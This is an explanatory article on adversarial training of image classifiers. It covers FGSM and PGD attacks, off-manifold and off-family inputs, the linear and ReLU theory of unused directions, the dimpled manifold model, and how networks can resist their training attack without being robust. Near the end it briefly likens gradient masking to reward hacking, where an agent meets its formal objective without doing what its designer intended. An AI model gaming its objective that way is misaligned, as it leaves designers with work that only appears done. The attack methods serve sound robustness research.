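# Off-manifold behaviour of adversarially trained neural networks

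## What does adversarial training fit, and what does it leave open?

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool. A network that labels photographs accurately can still mislabel one after specific changes to its pixels that are too small to notice. Adversarial training generates such altered images while the network is learning and fits the network to them, keeping the correct labels. Networks trained this way resist these changes far better than ordinary networks do. The training objective has no term for any other inputs, so it doesn't specify how the network should respond to them.

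### Classifiers and small perturbations

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, which for an image is a list of $d$ pixel values, and returns one of $k$ labels. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is smaller the more probability the network gives the correct label $y$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines an adversarial example at radius $\epsilon$ as a point $x' = x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ and $f(x') \ne y$, where the norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change $\delta$. The term "robust" therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated norm and radius.

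Three norms are in common use. Take an image of three pixels and the change $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0)$:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, here 0.4.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, here $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$.
- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.7.

A norm and a radius define a perturbation family, the set of changes an attacker can make. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual family is an $\ell_\infty$ ball that lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image has $d = 3{,}072$ values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a perturbation that changes every value by the full amount has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74 and an $\ell_1$ norm of about 96. This $\ell_2$ norm is the $\ell_\infty$ radius times $\sqrt{d}$, and *On the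 Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses the same factor to make $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets comparable. The two families still differ, because the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74 contains the whole $\ell_\infty$ family and many other perturbations, such as changing a single value from 0 to 1.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why changes as small as 0.031 can matter. If the model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ size stays at $\epsilon$. With 3,072 inputs and an average weight magnitude of 0.1, changing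 each input by 0.031 shifts the output by more than 9.

### The objective and its two steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, which for a training set of $N$ examples reads:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

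Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th training input and its label, $\delta_i$ is the change to that input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation family. The inner step holds the network fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most on each example. The outer step holds those changes fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples. If the outer step could drive the whole expression close to zero, the loss would be small even under the worst allowed change, so no change in $\mathcal{S}$ would make the network misclassify a training example.

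Adversarial training gives each altered image the same label $y$ as the original. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points, which is reasonable only while the altered image still shows the same thing. The family of allowed alterations therefore has to be small, so training supplies labels only near the original images.

Nobody can carry out the inner step exactly for a large network. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, point out that the problem is NP-hard, so practitioners rely on approximate searches. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It replaces the loss near $x$ with a straight-line approximation and jumps to the point in the $\ell_\infty$ family where that approximation is highest:

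$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The perturbation depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries. A gradient of $(0.2, -5, 0.01)$ gives the perturbation $(\epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon)$, which moves every pixel by the full allowance. This is the true worst case for logistic regression, but a deep network's loss can curve as the input changes, so the step can give a loss well below the maximum.

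Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves any point that has left the family back to the nearest point inside it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 from a random starting point. To update the weights, they used the gradient of the loss at the point PGD returned. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds here, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

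The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under a specified attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy against the whole family of allowed perturbations, because the attack may miss some that cause errors. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same network and the same family of perturbations, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

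### Which inputs the loss depends on

Those falling scores reflect a gap between the formal objective and the loss that training minimises. The objective takes the maximum over the whole family, but training computes the loss only at the single point that its search algorithm, the training attack, returns for each example. This divides input space into four regions.

| Region | Covered by the objective as written? | Enters the loss as computed? |
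|---|---|---|
| Natural training inputs | Yes, since $\delta = 0$ belongs to the family | Only if the trainer mixes in unaltered examples |
| Perturbed inputs that the training attack produces | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs inside the family that the attack misses | Yes, through the maximum | No |
| Inputs outside the family | No | No |

Many trainers also include unaltered examples; Goodfellow and colleagues gave them half the weight in the loss. The attack also produces different points as the parameters change, so over a long run the loss includes many points around each example. These are still a small sample of the family, and training on points chosen without the attack helps very little. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples and an adversarially trained one 17.9%. Networks trained on random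 noise from the same family still misclassified 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, even though they had correctly fitted thousands of points in the family.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, while granting that isolated worse points might exist. Because all 100,000 runs used the same kind of search, the result is stronger evidence about gradient search than about the whole family of allowed perturbations. Single-step training searches that family far less thoroughly, and with a large $\epsilon$, their FGSM-trained networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. When this kind of collapse happens suddenly during training, it is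 called catastrophic overfitting.

A newer result suggests that successful attacks use few directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes a small set of directions from the network's structure at a given input and removes them from the attacker's perturbations. This lowers attack success from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random set of the same size lowers it only to 25.42%. Mądry and colleagues had found that the worst points PGD reached around one image lay nearly at right angles to one another, about as far apart as random points. That is compatible with the newer result, because even a hundred-dimensional space contains a great many nearly perpendicular directions. If the newer finding holds generally, the training loss depends on the network's response along a small fraction of the available directions.

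### Off the manifold and outside the family

The data manifold is the low-dimensional set near which natural inputs are assumed to lie. Very few of the possible arrangements of 3,072 pixel values, for example, look like photographs. An input is off-manifold if it is away from that set, and off-family if the training perturbation family does not contain it. Writers on the subject often describe the unconstrained inputs as "off-manifold", which can mislead because an input can have either property without the other.

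Ordinary adversarial examples are off-manifold but within the family of perturbations used in adversarial training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, showed that they leave the manifold by using a synthetic data set whose manifold was known exactly. It consisted of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked classifiers with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3, and then found the closest point on the manifold to each adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, which means the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Handwritten characters give a simpler example. Some background pixels never vary in the data, so brightening one even slightly produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution.

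Rotation is the opposite case. A letter turned by 30 degrees is still on the manifold of that synthetic data set, because rotation is one of its coordinates. But its strokes now cover pixels that used to be background, which have changed by far more than 0.3. The same is true of photographs. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) rotated, shifted and rescaled every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured how far each had moved. None stayed inside the usual $\ell_p$ families, although people see the same object before and after.

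One family can also contain points both on and off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold too, though it took more effort, and argued that these are ordinary test errors. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) splits the risk under attack into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part, though it measures distance in the network's internal features rather than in pixels.

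Adversarial training therefore mostly fits the network's behaviour in a thin off-manifold shell around the data. It leaves open how the network behaves in the part of the shell that the attack misses and everywhere beyond the shell, including on many inputs that look natural.

### The argument in outline

One reason to expect trouble off the data manifold is that the loss constrains the network only at the inputs used to compute it. Many different functions fit those inputs equally well but disagree elsewhere, so the network's response elsewhere depends on something other than the training objective.

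A toy example makes the steps concrete. Let inputs be pairs $(x_1, x_2)$, with training points at $(1, 0)$, labelled positive, and $(-1, 0)$, labelled negative. The data manifold is the horizontal axis, and the attacker may move each coordinate by at most 0.1. Consider the functions

$$f_c(x) = x_1 + c \cdot \max(0, |x_2| - 0.1)$$

where the sign of $f_c$ gives the label. No allowed attack brings $|x_2|$ above 0.1, so the second term is zero throughout the family and every value of $c$ gives exactly the same adversarial loss, even with a perfect inner step. At the off-family point $(1, 0.5)$ the output is $1 + 0.4c$. With $c = 0$ the label is positive; with $c = -5$ it is negative. Training has nothing to say about which.

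If the model is restricted to linear functions $x_1 + w x_2$, the worst attack lowers the correct output by $0.1(1 + |w|)$. Adversarial training therefore pushes $w$ towards zero, which determines the response at $(1, 0.5)$ and at every other input. The first step of the argument holds for both models, but the second fails for the linear one because its only parameter, $w$, determines its outputs both on the family and outside it.

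For real networks, the best-known support for the second and third steps comes from work outside adversarial attacks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. Test accuracy barely changed, but behaviour on specially designed stress tests varied from run to run. These pipelines did not use adversarial training, so separate evidence is needed for adversarially trained networks.

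An adversarially trained network can have poor accuracy on perturbations outside the family used in training without its behaviour there being arbitrary. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, and the accuracy of an $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network fell from 98.65% to 1.20%. If every such network failed on the same images in the same way, the cause would lie in the data or the objective. According to D'Amour and colleagues, underspecification predicts that results will vary between runs, whereas a uniform drop points to a structural conflict between the training task and the desired behaviour.

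A stronger conjecture is that adversarial training removes weaknesses in the attacked directions and adds new ones in others. The MNIST result fits this, since an ordinary network kept 26.02% accuracy under the same rotations and shifts, more than the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network did better, with 6.02% against 2.80% for the ordinary one, so the two results together don't support the conjecture in general.

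Agreement between independently trained networks on off-family inputs would count against the main argument. Adversarial examples hint at such agreement because they often transfer, so an image built to fool one network frequently fools another with a different architecture. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that this would be odd if the errors were accidents of a particular training run. Proof that training cannot reach the alternative functions, even though they exist, would also count against the argument. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) considers this possibility for a network's derivatives in directions that leave the manifold. In principle, these derivatives can change without changing any output on the data. According to the paper, limited capacity, the optimiser's tendencies and explicit regularisation all constrain them in trained networks, and its experiments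 find them highly informative.

The strongest evidence that adversarial training generalises would be sensible behaviour well outside the range of perturbations used in training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained image classifiers against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 1, 3 or 10 and then attacked them with perturbations of size up to 30. The attacks also changed what human viewers reported seeing, while random perturbations of size 30 did not. If the networks' responses beyond size 10 had been arbitrary, the attacks would probably not have produced changes that people recognise.

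## Why does training not determine the response elsewhere?

Gradient descent changes a weight only if the loss depends on it. When an input is zero in every training example, its weight has no effect on the loss, so it keeps its initial value. An attacker can exploit this even in a linear model with some such inputs.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 inputs computes a score $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$ and outputs "positive" when the score is above zero. The last 900 inputs are zero in every training example, like the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits. Initialisation draws each weight at random with mean 0 and variance 1/1,000.

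For a training example with label $y = \pm 1$, the gradient for weight $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = L'(y f(x)) \cdot y \cdot x_j$$

The last factor is zero for every unused input, so gradient descent never changes those 900 weights. Their expected squared length is 900 × 1/1,000 = 0.9, so their combined length is about 0.95.

Suppose the trained model gives a test example a score of 3. An attacker who may change only the unused inputs lowers the score fastest by moving them directly against their weights, which reduces it by 0.95 per unit of length. A change of length 3.2 therefore takes the score just below zero. If the used inputs have a typical size of 1, the example has length 10, and the attack changes each unused input by only about 0.11. A random change of the same length to the unused inputs has a typical overlap with the weights of $1/\sqrt{900}$, or one thirtieth.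 It moves the score by only about 0.1, so testing the model with random noise would miss the weakness.

Adversarial training with an attack that can alter 50 of the unused inputs shrinks the weights on those inputs, because the attack always moves the inputs against their weights and smaller weights reduce the loss. If training takes all 50 weights to zero, the other 850 still have a combined length of 0.92, and the reversing push grows only to about 3.25. This length depends on the square root of the number of inputs left over, so training has to cover most of the unused inputs before an attacker needs a much larger push.

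| Unused inputs covered in training | Combined length of the remaining unused weights | Shortest push along unused inputs that reverses a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 3.16 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 3.25 |
| 450 | 0.67 | 4.47 |
| 675 | 0.47 | 6.32 |
| 890 | 0.10 | 30 |

An evaluation that perturbed only the 50 covered inputs would find no weakness at all.

### The same effect in ReLU networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for a simple neural network. The network has $m$ hidden units and computes

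$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0, \, w_i \cdot x)$$

The training data lie in a linear subspace $P$ of the $d$-dimensional input space, with $\ell$ dimensions perpendicular to it. Each entry of the first-layer weight vectors $w_i$ starts as a random draw with variance $1/d$. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains only these vectors, and the output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. The gradient for each $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, which all lie in $P$, so training does not change $\hat{w}_i$, the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$.

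The new difficulty is that a hidden unit outputs zero whenever $w_i \cdot x$ is negative, so a perturbation can switch units on and off. For an input with a positive score, the proof uses the perturbation

$$z = \alpha \left( \sum_{u_i < 0} \hat{w}_i - \sum_{u_i > 0} \hat{w}_i \right)$$

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so adding a multiple of $\hat{w}_i$ to the input affects mainly unit $i$. The perturbation therefore raises $w_i \cdot x$ for every unit with a negative output weight (a negative unit) and lowers it for every unit with a positive one (a positive unit). Any unit that switches also helps the attacker, because positive units can only turn off and negative units can only turn on. With a large enough $\alpha$, the negative units that were already active are enough to reverse the score.

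The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 5(m e^{-\ell/16} + d^{-1/2})$ over the initial weights, the perturbation reverses the label of an input $x_0$ in $P$, and its length is at most

$$8\sqrt{2} \; |N(x_0)| \; \frac{m}{k} \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of active units whose output weight opposes the current label. The direction of $z$ is the same for every $x_0$, except that its sign flips when the score is negative, so one direction works for the whole subspace.

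The constants make this bound loose. For a score of 3, with a quarter of the units active on the opposing side and nine tenths of the directions unused, it is about 143. An input with entries of typical size 1 has length $\sqrt{d}$, which exceeds 143 only when $d$ is above about 20,000. The theorem matters because, at a fixed score, the bound does not grow with $d$, while the length of the input does. The scores also stay small, at least for the least confident training examples, because the gradient of the logistic loss almost vanishes once their scores reach about $\log^2 d$.

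The condition on $\ell$ is more restrictive. For inputs with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, no network with more than eight hidden units satisfies it. Melamed and colleagues attribute this to their method of proof. They also proved, without any such condition, that the gradient perpendicular to the data has length at least $\sqrt{k\ell/2md}$, where $k$ now counts all active units. With half the units active and nine tenths of the directions unused, the bound is 0.47. This is weaker evidence, because even where the gradient is large, the function can level off before the label changes. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) extends the theory of two-layer networks to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and relates the size of the attack to the number of unused dimensions.

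If leftover initial weights cause the weakness, making them smaller should reduce it, and Melamed and colleagues proved that the perpendicular gradient shrinks in proportion to the scale of the initial weights. Weight decay has a similar effect because it multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, and nothing in the data pushes the unused weights back up. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the unused weights halve in about 14,000 steps, which would double the push needed to reverse the output in the linear example.

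Their experiments support this explanation. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST images compressed to 32 dimensions and on points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in a 784-dimensional space. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by a larger factor made both unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data harder, but had little effect on attacks confined to the data's subspace.

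### Unused pixels in a convolutional network

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added unused inputs to CIFAR-10 images by spreading the pixels apart and filling the gaps with a constant value. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on these images without adversarial training. A PGD attack with the usual budget of 8/255 cut its accuracy from 95.63% to zero. When they reset the inserted pixels in the attacked images to the constant but kept the attack's changes to the real pixels, accuracy rose to 88.11%.

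This shows where the damage occurs, but not that the network would be robust without the inserted pixels. The attack did not account for the reset, and an ordinary network trained on the original images kept only 0.07% accuracy under PGD.

The weakness also has a different source than in the linear example. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image. With most spacings, each weight is applied to real pixels at some positions and inserted ones at others, so the data train it. The network is sensitive to the inserted pixels because it applies these trained weights to them.

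In one of the exceptions, the filter moved two pixels at a time and every second row and column was real, so some weights were multiplied only by inserted zeros, as in the linear example. Resetting the inserted pixels restored just 0.01% accuracy, so the attack must have succeeded through the real ones. Bai and colleagues attribute such cases to uneven sampling of the inserted pixels. Weight decay may be a simpler explanation, because they used it in training and it would have shrunk any weight that received no gradient.

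### Directions in which the data vary only slightly

Photographs vary at least slightly in most directions. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and the remaining 5% is spread over more than 2,800 others. Weights in those other directions therefore receive a weak gradient. Compressing the data to remove unused dimensions has not made networks robust in practice, which suggests that these dimensions are only part of the problem.

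Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, offer an explanation based on the speed of training. They treat high-variance directions as lying along the manifold and low-variance directions as leaving it. Gradient descent uses one step size for every direction, and the steepest direction limits how large it can be. A simple quadratic loss shows the consequence:

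$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_\parallel^2 e_\parallel^2 + \sigma_\perp^2 e_\perp^2\right)$$

$e_\parallel$ and $e_\perp$ are the errors in the two weights, and $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations of the data in the two directions. A step size of $1/\sigma_\parallel^2$ removes $e_\parallel$ in one step but multiplies $e_\perp$ by $1 - (\sigma_\perp/\sigma_\parallel)^2$. If the data vary a tenth as much in the second direction as in the first, halving $e_\perp$ takes 69 steps. If they vary a hundredth as much, it takes about 6,900.

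This matters when the low-variance direction carries information about the label. Haldar and colleagues give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak distinguishes these, but it varies much less. A classifier learns to use wing length quickly, and its loss becomes small because few examples overlap. It learns to use the beak much more slowly, so for a long time its boundary lies close to some examples, and a small change to the beak feature moves them across it. If wing length separated the classes completely, learning to use the beak slowly would not matter.

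The proofs cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. The number of training steps needed to fit the low-variance direction grows with $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$, while the number needed for the high-variance direction does not depend on this ratio. The loss falls quickly to a threshold set by the overlap between the classes, then falls at the slower rate of the low-variance direction. The training loss can therefore be low while the low-variance direction is still poorly fitted.

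One prediction is that robustness should keep improving long after the loss and test accuracy have levelled off. Another is that it should improve faster with a second-order optimiser, which adjusts its step to the curvature in each direction. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), a preprint, tested both on small convolutional networks without adversarial training. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, although the loss was close to zero after about ten. Accuracy under PGD rose throughout on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. It rose much faster with KFAC, an approximate second-order method, and reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.3. An ordinary MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues had kept 3.5% accuracy at that budget. The preprint used only a first-order optimiser for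 CIFAR-10, for 4,000 epochs, and reported about 60% accuracy at 8/255.

The CIFAR-10 figure is surprisingly high, exceeding the 47.04% that Haldar and colleagues quote for an adversarially trained network, even though this network never saw an attacked image. However, the experiments used only PGD to measure robustness. After thousands of epochs at near-zero loss, the gradient that PGD follows can become too small for a computer to represent accurately, and the attack may then fail even though adversarial examples remain. The experiments show that accuracy under PGD rises with long training, but it is less certain that the networks became robust. The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals between layers.

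This theory also suggests how adversarial training might help. The altered images vary by up to $\epsilon$ in directions where the originals hardly vary, which raises $\sigma_\perp$ and speeds up learning there. If the standard deviation in one direction goes from 0.01 to 0.1 while $\sigma_\parallel$ stays at 1, learning in that direction becomes about a hundred times faster. An attack that uses only a few directions leaves learning in the others as slow as before, much like the 850 uncovered inputs in the linear example.

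### The dimpled manifold model

The theorems above concern flat data sets and simple networks. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a more general account of where a trained network puts its decision boundary, the surface where the network scores two labels equally.

In a three-dimensional picture, the natural images form a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a box, with red and blue training points scattered over it. According to the model, the decision boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, dipping slightly below it at red points and rising slightly above it at blue ones. These shallow bulges, called dimples, separate the classes without a vertical wall winding between the red and blue clusters. The network can separate them this way because it is free to use the directions perpendicular to the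 sheet, and a steep gradient in those directions means that shallow dimples are enough.

An attacker can therefore make the network classify a cat as guacamole by moving the image straight down through the nearby boundary, without travelling to the real guacamole images elsewhere on the sheet. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and usually look like noise rather than like the target class.

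In a later revision of the paper, Shamir and colleagues divide training into a fast "clinging" phase, in which the boundary moves towards the sheet, and a slower "dimpling" phase, in which it bends around the labelled points. They plotted both phases for small networks with two or three inputs. The boundary for CIFAR-10 can't be plotted, so they measured its average distance from the test images during training. The distance fell over the first few epochs and then fluctuated, but it was already small at the start, so the clinging phase is much less pronounced than in the plots.

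They also ran PGD on image classifiers while restricting it to directions along or perpendicular to an estimated manifold. Perpendicular attacks succeeded with much smaller perturbations than attacks along the manifold, and these were only slightly larger than those of an unrestricted attack. This result fits the model, but a network that was equally sensitive in every direction would also produce it. Suppose the manifold has 100 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional input space. If such a network were locally linear, an attack along the manifold would need a perturbation about 5.5 times as long as a perpendicular attack would. The perpendicular perturbation would be less than 2% longer than the unrestricted one. The difference in the number of dimensions could therefore explain the pattern even if the decision boundary did not cling to the manifold. A better test would compare the sensitivity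 per direction.

In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples and leaves the rest of the boundary much as it was. If each altered image lies $2\epsilon$ from its original, on the far side of the boundary, the dimples must become about $2\epsilon$ deeper to put both images on the correct side. The boundary must then turn more sharply, which would explain why adversarial training is harder and often reduces accuracy on natural images. As the dimples deepen, the shortest route to the boundary turns partly along the sheet. This could explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce changes that resemble the target class. But a step perpendicular to the sheet would still change the label if it were slightly larger than before.

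The best-known alternative comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that ordinary networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and that adversarial training makes networks rely on patterns that are harder to reverse. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, though the accounts differ on how much adversarial training changes. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues is some evidence for a larger change. If a slightly larger perpendicular step were enough, an attack with three times the training budget should rarely have needed to produce changes that people recognise.

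Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine-learning papers, also disagreed with the model in a 2021 video. He proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead and published code for replicating the experiments.

A decision boundary that lies close to the manifold but outside it does not explain adversarial examples on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues count these as ordinary test errors, but *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a case where that label fits less well. A network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 made no errors on 10 million random test points, yet it misclassified some other points on the spheres. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) examines how much such examples contribute to networks' poor performance under attack. The cause of adversarial examples remains an open problem, according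 to the survey of rival explanations in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024).

### What training over a full ball does determine

In the linear example, adversarial training failed because the attack reached only 50 of the 900 unused inputs. An attack that can change every input removes this gap. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analyse logistic regression trained against every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size up to $c$. The worst perturbation lowers the correct score by $c$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss on one example becomes

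$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-y \, w \cdot x \, + \, c\|w\|_1}\right)$$

Under adversarial training, every nonzero weight adds to the loss, even if its input is zero throughout the data. Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the weight direction with the largest margin under attack, provided a linear classifier can still separate the classes after every allowed perturbation. A nonzero weight on an unused input can only reduce this margin, so that weight must be zero in the limiting direction. Because the model is linear, a classifier with this direction does not respond to unused inputs, however far they move from zero.

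Convergence is slow, though. The error in the direction after $t$ steps shrinks like $\ln\ln t / \ln t$, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. Feng and Paudice also give a two-point data set on which training is this slow.

A deep network is nonlinear, so training over a full ball determines much less than it would for a linear model. If the inner search is exact and the loss is close to zero, training fixes the label in every direction around a training example, but only up to the ball's radius. Beyond that, the label could still change, as with $f_c$ in the earlier toy example.

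*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* concludes that flat minima, solutions whose loss barely changes when the weights change a little, guarantee robustness in a neighbourhood of the data but not beyond it. In its experiments, adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, so a small gradient at a point does not show that the network is right there.

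The region that training covers is also tiny. The $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 8/255 around the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together fill less than one part in $10^{3689}$ of the space of possible images. Volume is a poor measure of practical coverage because most of that space is noise, but the rotated and shifted photographs from the previous section also lie outside the balls.

### What "arbitrary" means

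Researchers often call a network's behaviour away from its training data arbitrary. Here, "arbitrary" means only that the loss does not determine the response. The response may still be predictable, because other parts of the training process can determine it.

The linear example shows that a response can be predictable even when the training data do not determine it. The direction of the push that reverses the score depends entirely on the random draw of the 900 weights, but the length needed hardly depends on it. The combined length of the weights falls between 0.90 and 0.99 for about 95% of random seeds, so the reversing push almost always has a length between 3.0 and 3.3. With enough weight decay, the unused weights go to zero for every seed, and the response becomes fully predictable, though the data still do not determine it. Architecture can also make the response predictable, as it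 did when Bai and colleagues' network applied trained filter weights to inserted pixels.

*How to track your tangent space* shows how much freedom a language model's outputs leave in its off-manifold response. The paper studies the J-lens, a tool that estimates from a model's internal state which words the state is leading towards. It proves that, under mild conditions, one can change this readout without changing the model's outputs on its data, by altering only how the model responds to internal states that never occur. It also describes training a small add-on that erased chosen concepts from the readout in this way. The paper nevertheless calls the off-manifold response of an unmodified model "not arbitrary", given the constraints on trained networks mentioned earlier. It uses the word in its everyday sense, so this does not conflict with the narrower claim about the loss.

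Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is the clearest evidence that the response is often far from random. Leftover initial weights cannot explain this transfer, because in the linear example the push that reverses one model's score would move the score of a second, separately initialised model by only about 0.1. Slow learning in low-variance directions could produce shared errors, because the networks have similar data and optimisers. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the common shape of the image manifold may help explain transfer, but they list transfer as the main open problem for their model.

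## How can a network resist its training attack without being robust?

A network can also fail inside the perturbation family, at points the training attack never produces. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at the usual budget of 8/255. It classified 85.18% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with the same budget. The network still resisted FGSM, so testing it only against the training attack would not have revealed the failure.

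### Label leaking and gradient masking

Signs of the problem appeared in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The trained network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 88.7% after FGSM had changed each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The paper called this higher accuracy on attacked images label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label that a network can learn to recognise.

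The effect vanished with a single-step attack that pushes the image towards the least likely class and never uses the correct label. The network trained with this attack still wasn't robust. With changes of up to 16, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under the single-step attack but only 1.5% under a multi-step version, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking even with attacks that don't use the correct label. It suggested that the leaking instead occurs because, after single-step training, a step meant to raise the loss can lower it.

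Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why training permits this. An expressive network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples in two very different ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. Or it can have a low loss at the point FGSM returns and a high loss elsewhere in the family:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

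The training loss is equally low in both cases. They compared the second to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer intended.

Adversarial training made the gradients of Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network misleading rather than small. Their average length was 0.17, against 0.10 in an ordinary network of the same design. The single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, compared with 19% on the ordinary network. It caused errors on 26.6% of images. Taking a random step before following the gradient, within the same total budget, caused errors on 64.8%, more than the 58.3% caused by two gradient steps.

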